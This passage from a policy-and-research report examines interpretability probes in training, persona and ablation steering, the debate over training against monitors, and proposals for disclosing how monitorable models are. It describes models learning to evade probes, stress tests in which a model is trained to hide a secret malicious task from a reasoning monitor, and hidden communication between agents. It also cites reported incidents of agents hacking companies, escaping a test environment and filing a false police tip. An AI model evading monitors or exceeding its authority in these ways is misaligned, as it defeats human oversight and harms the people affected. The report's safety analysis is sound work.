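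Li and colleagues, cited in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found that monitors trained on cheating that a prompt asked for may miss cheating that develops during reinforcement learning. This is a problem for monitors like the one in *HACKTRACE*, which was trained on prompted cheating.

### Features as rewards

The most encouraging result comes from Goodfire's own researchers. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma 3 12B to invent fewer facts in long answers. Their method uses four probes:

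1. One probe marks the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each claim is invented.
2. For each suspect claim, the program asks the model in a separate context to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. A language model also scores whether the reply is clear and relevant, and the product of these scores is the reward for reinforcement learning.

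The team trained the probes on examples labeled by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used web search to check the facts. The team estimates that having Gemini grade every reply in the first 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

The reward came from probes that read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text written by the model in training. The model in training could therefore raise its reward only by writing something different, not by rearranging its own activations.

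The full method reduced the model's invented claims by 58%. The team attributes 10 points of this to the model inventing less in the first place and 13 points to replies that resolved invented claims. The other 35 points came from inserting the replies into the answer as the model wrote it, after which the model made fewer mistakes in the rest of the text.

Much of the benefit did not require training the model. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring probes and its own corrections inserted, achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained model achieved without inserted corrections. The 58% reduction also depends on extra compute at inference, because the model writes 32 replies to each suspect claim and the probes select the best. Even then, the monitor detected only 56% of the invented claims, and the replies failed to resolve 42% of the detected claims.

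The loss of capability appears small. On nine of ten standard tests, the trained model scored within a point of the original. On the tenth, a broad knowledge test (MMLU), it fell from 69.2 to 67.2. These tests may be too crude to show every loss, since the team measured the original model at 23.3 on a mathematics test where its developer reports 83.8. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not become more accurate by saying less. Inserting corrections reduced the number of claims to 59.1.

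The scoring probes also worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, so training against them had not made them less effective, at least in the one training run the team checked. But Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the model could have learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes without recording a lower score. Prasad and colleagues audited labels by hand to reduce this risk.

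The task also favoured this approach. A coding model can cheat to get a reward it could not earn honestly, but nothing in this training rewarded Gemma for inventing facts. Gemma therefore gained almost nothing from bad behaviour, and even a modest detector could be enough to favour accuracy. The researchers conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but accept that further training might change this. Their result is good evidence for using probes where honesty is not much harder than dishonesty, but weaker evidence for using them where a model gains a lot by cheating.

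### Changing what the model learns from its data

Developers can also use internals in training without scoring them. Researchers at Anthropic published one such method in 2025, based on what they call persona vectors. A persona vector is the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait such as malice or sycophancy. They find it by prompting the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtracting the averages:

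v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The vector can be used to monitor the trait, or to suppress it in a finished model by subtracting v from the activations. Preventative steering does something less obvious and adds the unwanted trait during fine-tuning:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation and α sets the strength. Suppose the answers in a dataset are sycophantic enough to pull the activation along v from 0 to 3. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model produces the 3 by itself. If the training program adds 3, the model already fits that aspect of the data and its weights have little reason to change. Once training ends, the program stops adding the vector and the activation returns to 0. Adding only 2 would leave the weights to learn the remaining 1.

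In tests on two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, preventative steering limited the growth of malice, sycophancy and invented facts, with little or no loss on MMLU. Subtracting the vector from the finished model also reduced these traits but harmed capability more. Adding the vector during training takes negligible compute and doesn't change how the finished model runs, but the developer has to know which traits to look for.

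Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a direction instead of adding one. Researchers first look for directions that represent an unwanted concept, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and work out what each one means. During fine-tuning, the program then deletes the part of every activation that lies along such a direction:

h′ = h − (h · u) u

Here u is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), deleting the part of h that lies along u leaves (0, 4). The model then has to learn the task without using the concept. After training, the program stops deleting that part.

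Casademunt and colleagues (2025) tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Ablation cut these answers about tenfold without making the model worse at its training task. This again adds very little computation, but someone has to interpret the candidate directions and choose which to remove. Neel Nanda, who co-authored the paper, is more cautious in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, writing that the approach "seems to somewhat work".

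Neither method rewards the model for keeping a detector from firing, but either can still fail if the model needs the unwanted concept to fit the training data. Goodfire gives the example of training a model on mathematics solutions written in pirate slang. Deleting the pirate direction from the weight updates fails because the model needs the slang to predict the text, so it learns another way to represent it. By contrast, a model trained on insecure code can learn to write that code without becoming malicious in general.

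Nanda concludes that training generally finds the easiest way to perform well. When a model could perform well in two ways, an intervention only has to be slightly stronger than the model's bias toward the wrong one. But an intervention that blocks the only way to perform well has to withstand the full optimization pressure of training.

### Should interpretability stay out of training?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on how it got there or on the tools used to find out. Those tools show when a model is misbehaving, and training on them teaches the model to evade them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends a weaker norm, that developers should prefer not to train a model's written reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal.

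Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, calls it an "isolated demand for rigor" to forbid training on model internals. All alignment training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, such as the human ratings in RLHF, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but not on activations. Reward models are a precedent raised in the discussion under his post. Some are basically probes on a language model's last layer, and using them does not seem to have harmed interpretability much. John Wentworth is stricter than Mowshowitz. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he objects even to RLHF, because training on outputs also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

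The strongest reason to keep interpretability out of training is that it can then serve as an independent check on the finished model. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another, but both sets may miss the same problems. A critic in *goodfire and training on interpretability* argues that training pressure moves into the parts of the model that nobody understands, where the second set of tools may not find it either. Two probes trained on the same labels would be a poor safeguard, and it would be more independent to train with a probe and test against a record of what the model did, such as whether it edited the tests.

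The developer's response when a model fails the held-out check also matters. Suppose a laboratory trains ten models, of which five are honest, four are openly deceptive and one hides its deception. If it discards the four that fail the check, six models remain, one of them deceptive, and the check has not influenced how any of them was trained. The check would shape every model throughout training if it were used as a reward. But if the laboratory keeps adjusting its methods until a model passes, the check gradually becomes a training signal too.

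Nanda worries most about repeatedly retraining a probe during training, for example every 100 steps. Each new probe detects what the model had learned to hide from the last one, which probably makes the training more effective, but the model may end up with activations that no simple probe can read. If the probe is frozen instead, he thinks researchers could probably train a new one that works afterwards, but one commenter on his post guesses that reinforcement learning against one probe would teach the model to evade others.

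Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that straightforward ways of training language models on interpretability signals are almost certainly a bad idea. He sees the human brain as a possible exception, because he thinks learned beliefs trigger feelings such as compassion without those feelings directly rewriting the beliefs. An AI system built this way would use the reading of its beliefs to change only its desires. He later added that this would not be fully reliable, because a deceptive plan that went undetected by chance would still earn a reward and become more common. Current language models also lack separate parts for beliefs and desires.

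Nanda also questions how useful the test set is now. He does not trust any existing lie detector, and regards Anthropic's use of interpretability in its safety reports as experimental. If the test set is still weak, losing some of it does less harm today, though developers would also lose the chance to improve it. He expects leading firms to leave internals out of training for now because changing their software would take a lot of work, but another commenter estimates that the changes would take a few days at most.

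## Programmes and rules proposed for balancing the three goals

Whether developers should keep interpretability out of training depends partly on what they want it for. Several groups have proposed research programmes that answer this question differently. Others have proposed rules for firms that could save compute by making their models harder to interpret.

### Interpretability as a design goal

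Sengupta and colleagues want developers to plan for interpretability from the start. Their main reason is that training methods such as RLHF change a model's outputs but not its internal logic, so a model can behave well for bad reasons. They also distrust explanations added to a finished model. SHAP, a popular tool, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. In one study they describe, researchers manipulated SHAP so that it attributed a model's decisions to a harmless attribute such as age, when the model had based them on a sensitive one such as race.

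They prefer methods that trace causes by intervening on a model's components. These methods need skilled researchers and a lot of compute, and do not yet work on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They also warn of "explanation theater", convincing accounts of a model that fail when tested.

The main objection to the programme is the amount of compute it requires. Weight-sparse transformers, the most thorough attempt to design a readable language model, need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones. A less demanding version of the programme would only avoid designs that make reasoning harder to follow. For example, Redwood Research regards backpropagating through a model's written tokens as especially likely to make them hard to monitor, because training could gradually change what they mean to the model. A developer who avoids this technique gives up any performance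 it would have added, but doesn't need the extra compute for a sparse model.

### Practical tools or complete understanding

Barez and colleagues divide the field into six orientations. Four are studying how models learn, tracing behaviour to its causes over time, asking models to explain themselves, and automating the analysis. The other two, pragmatic and ambitious interpretability, differ on how much people need to understand.

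In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was taking the pragmatic approach, moving away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and working directly on problems that matter for safety. It did so partly because sparse autoencoders had given disappointing results in practical tests. For each problem, the team looks for a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, and tries the simplest method first.

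The company's probes for Gemini fit this approach, whose weak point is the proxy task. If the team had tested its simplest probe only on short prompts, it would have missed how badly the probe failed on very long ones.

Ambitious interpretability aims to explain models well enough to predict their behaviour in untested situations. OpenAI's researchers have done this only in a tiny sparse model, where they used a circuit to predict a failure. The ambitious programme therefore offers little to a developer who has to release a product next month. It may still be worth funding, because pragmatic methods give much weaker reasons to trust a model outside its tests.

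Barez and colleagues list risks that apply to both programmes. Partial understanding can create false confidence, tools can fail once a model is in use, and attackers can exploit what researchers learn. For example, anyone who has a model's weights can delete the direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests. Interpretability also competes with other safety work for money and researchers.

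### Amodei's target for 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for urgency in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be unacceptable for people not to know how they worked. He wanted something like a brain scan for models. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 interpretability could reliably detect most problems in a model.

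The tools available in late 2026 fall well short of this. Anthropic's Jacobian lens covers only a small part of a model's activations, and its probes for questions about weapons detect a problem that people had already defined and labelled. Neither is a general scan for unknown problems. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, is pessimistic about other remedies too. According to the introduction to his lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes for models that cheat.

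Such a scan could provide evidence of what a model believed when it failed. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, in recent incidents an Anthropic model that hacked another company wrongly believed it was in a simulation, while OpenAI's model knew what it was doing. These two failures call for different remedies, and a developer needs evidence of the model's beliefs to tell them apart.

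Amodei's argument implies that if powerful systems arrive before the scan, monitors that need little compute and that developers can use now will have helped more. He has since called for a voluntary slowdown, at least among American laboratories, which would also give interpretability research more time.

### Using interpretability to improve models

Developers would have more reason to fund interpretability if it also made models cheaper or more capable. Zhang and colleagues base their programme on this idea and cover eight areas of application, from safety to efficient training. They argue that scaling up models, data and compute is running into bottlenecks, so further progress will require changing components inside the model.

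This premise looks doubtful, since OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest that pretraining improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. But methods that improve models with little compute are useful even if scaling still works. One such method, from *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, made models safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests, so researchers need to measure how each change affects the other goals.

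### Redwood Research's disclosure proposal

A research programme doesn't bind anyone who chooses to ignore it. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended that leading developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, is more specific. It would have each firm do the following:

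1. Report the rough distribution of opaque serial depth (how much consecutive calculation a model can do between readable points) across its near-frontier models, and have an outsider verify it. This covers general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier, including internal prototypes.
2. Share evidence about monitorability regularly, for example every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings.
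3. Publish a policy on which architectures could hide more reasoning, what evidence would show that they are safe to use, and how the firm trades performance against monitorability.

The proposal includes prototypes because abandoning an architecture costs a firm less early in development. The outside evaluator might not need to see the architecture. Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees could be enough if staff also had a way to report false statements to the evaluator.

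Some of the evidence would come from stress tests. Testers give a model an ordinary job, such as repairing a server, and a secret malicious one, while a monitor reads its reasoning. They first tell the model to avoid detection, then optimise the prompt, and then fine-tune the model to hide what it is doing. The less of the secret job the model can complete without getting caught, the more monitorable it is.

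Depth figures alone would miss other problems besides the effects of post-training. For example, they may rise only slightly when agents share parts of their attention keys and values, even though this could let the agents communicate unseen. Redwood Research therefore suggests a second measure based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Suppose that in past models, each point gained without written reasoning came with two points overall. On that trend, a new training method that adds four points without written reasoning would add eight overall. If it adds only four overall, it has disproportionately improved hidden reasoning.

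The drawback is that firms would reveal some of their intellectual property, which Redwood Research considers justified by the public interest. A more basic objection is that the proposal sets no limit, so a firm could comply by publishing a policy that always puts performance first.

Verification also depends on employees' willingness to talk to outsiders. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom were lead authors on the 2025 position paper on monitorability. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a news report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies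 on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Whoever is right, employees may now be more cautious about speaking to an outside evaluator.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI accepts much of this in principle. Kahn reports that Pachocki called strengthening chain-of-thought monitoring a core goal of OpenAI's research and promised to share more about Astra's architecture. In an essay discussed in TechRadar's *We can’t control AI*, Pachocki also called for safety thresholds that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. On 9 October, OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI" and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

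None of these statements contains a number that outsiders could hold OpenAI to. The closest is Pachocki's claim, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If OpenAI promised to keep future models within that range and let outsiders verify this, it would come close to doing what Redwood Research wants.

### Why a firm might not pay for readable reasoning

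In this invented example, two AI firms each earn 100 from customers and spend 50 on compute. Making their models' reasoning readable would raise each firm's compute bill by 20%, or 10. If only one firm pays for this, it also loses 10 in profit to its rival, which can offer lower prices or a more capable model. A firm that doesn't pay loses an average of 14 through accidents that a monitor reading the reasoning would have prevented. The table shows one firm's profit.

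| | Rival pays for readable reasoning | Rival does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Firm pays | 40 | 30 |
| Firm does not pay | 46 | 36 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns 6 more by not paying. The rival faces the same choice, so neither pays and each earns 36, although each would have earned 40 if both had paid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on how much of the damage from accidents the firm bears. If accidents cost it more than 20, it would pay for readable reasoning whatever its rival did. If they cost it less than 10 because other people bear most of the damage, both firms would be better off if neither paid. They would then share an interest in opposing a rule, which could be justified only by the harm to the public.

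Developers face competitive pressure. Kahn notes that many businesses complain about the cost of the most advanced models. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed methods similar to Astra's looping.

The real premium could be far from 20%. If a looped model can match an ordinary one with half the compute, as some studies suggest, a firm that refuses to use loops needs twice the compute, a premium of 100%. *The Specter Of Neuralese* reports a much smaller estimate of what looping adds, obtained by asking Fable, an AI model. Fable estimated that running twice as many layers by looping would improve a model by 0.03 of a generation, where one generation is the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Doubling the number of real layers would add about 0.25. An AI model's guess is weak evidence, but if it is roughly right, a firm gives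 up little by not looping.

### What would change the firm's choice

A standard binding both firms would rule out the cases in which only one pays, and both would earn 40 instead of 36. Kokotajlo replied to Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, which is a reason to want such a standard. The standard would have to cover all serious competitors, because a third firm outside it could take customers from both.

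Disclosure lets each firm check whether the other is paying, which makes a voluntary agreement easier to keep, and it lets customers tell the products apart. It does not change the figures in the table by itself, but if customers would pay more than 6 extra for reasoning verified as readable, a firm would provide it whatever its rival did. A bank that has to explain an agent's mistakes might pay that much, but someone looking for a recipe probably wouldn't.

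Cheaper methods could also solve the problem. If readable reasoning cost less than 4 instead of 10, the firm would pay for it even if it still lost 10 to its rival.

Liability is another option. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability. They describe incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, Anthropic's submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies. To decide who is responsible for such damage, an investigator needs to know whether the agent followed an instruction, misunderstood its situation or knowingly exceeded its authority.

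In the example, readable reasoning would be worth paying for if liability raised the firm's accident costs from 14 to more than 20. But liability could also make unreadable reasoning more attractive, because a developer may avoid paying if nobody can prove why its unreadable model caused harm. Courts could counter this by presuming that the developer is at fault when it cannot explain what its model did.

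### Has anyone adopted such a rule?

No company, government or standards body appears to have adopted a firm limit on unreadable reasoning by late November 2026. The European Union comes closest. Constantin writes that under the EU's code of practice, the monitorability reports requested in the 2025 position paper are filed with the EU's AI Office. However, the code is voluntary, and it requires a report on how monitorable a model is but sets no minimum.

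There have also been efforts to create a monitorability standard across laboratories, and one commenter quoted by Mowshowitz says the three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI were central to them. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three asked OpenAI to preserve the monitorability of its leading models and to keep its promise to embed outside auditors.

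Competition law may complicate an agreement between firms. Amodei argues that AI firms need at least a waiver before they can agree to slow down, because regulators could otherwise treat a joint slowdown as collusion. An agreement to accept higher computing costs might raise a similar problem. Aiden Gomez, founder of the smaller AI firm Cohere, asks whether a few dominant companies should set safety standards for everyone. Redwood Research's proposal partly avoids this objection because it covers only models near the frontier.

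A binding US law looks difficult to pass. After the November elections, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill that President Trump opposed would need up to 40 Republican votes in the House and up to 11 in the Senate. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports could get that much support. Whistleblower protection would make Redwood Research's form of verification more practical, though it would not limit unreadable reasoning.

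### Is readable reasoning worth the price?

Some sceptics think monitorability is too fragile to build rules on, and OpenAI's November study is good evidence for their view. If better text prediction is enough to improve hidden reasoning, a firm could keep its models' depth constant and publish every figure Redwood Research wants, and its models could still become harder to monitor each year. In that study, Pachocki and his colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. If monitorability declines, OpenAI will need something to replace it. Financial Express reports that the company is looking into activation monitoring, among other methods.

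This is a strong argument against relying on monitorability alone, but not much of a reason to oppose disclosure, because regular stress tests would show when chain-of-thought monitoring was about to stop working. Developers need to know that early enough to build an alternative.

Other sceptics think avoiding looping brings too little benefit to justify the lost efficiency. Like Raschka, Astral Codex Ten compares limited looping to adding ordinary layers, which developers did for years without much complaint. Developers also have a reason to limit loops, because more computation per token means fewer tokens for the same compute budget. Language models learn to reason largely from human text, so developers can't yet train them to loop indefinitely without writing anything down.

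A firm could also spend the money on other safeguards. Anthropic's cascade of probes and a language model detects people who misuse a model and adds far less than 20% to the compute bill. But a firm that gave up readable reasoning for probes today would rely on them to catch the model's own misbehaviour, and they have had little testing for that purpose.

A firm may need to pay the premium only on tasks where an agent could do serious damage. If such tasks use a tenth of the firm's compute, a 20% premium on them adds 2% to the total bill. In the two-firm example, the premium would then cost 1 instead of 10, and the firm would pay it without any rule as long as those tasks caused most of the accidents. A developer can vary how long a model reasons on each task, but varying the architecture by task is harder.
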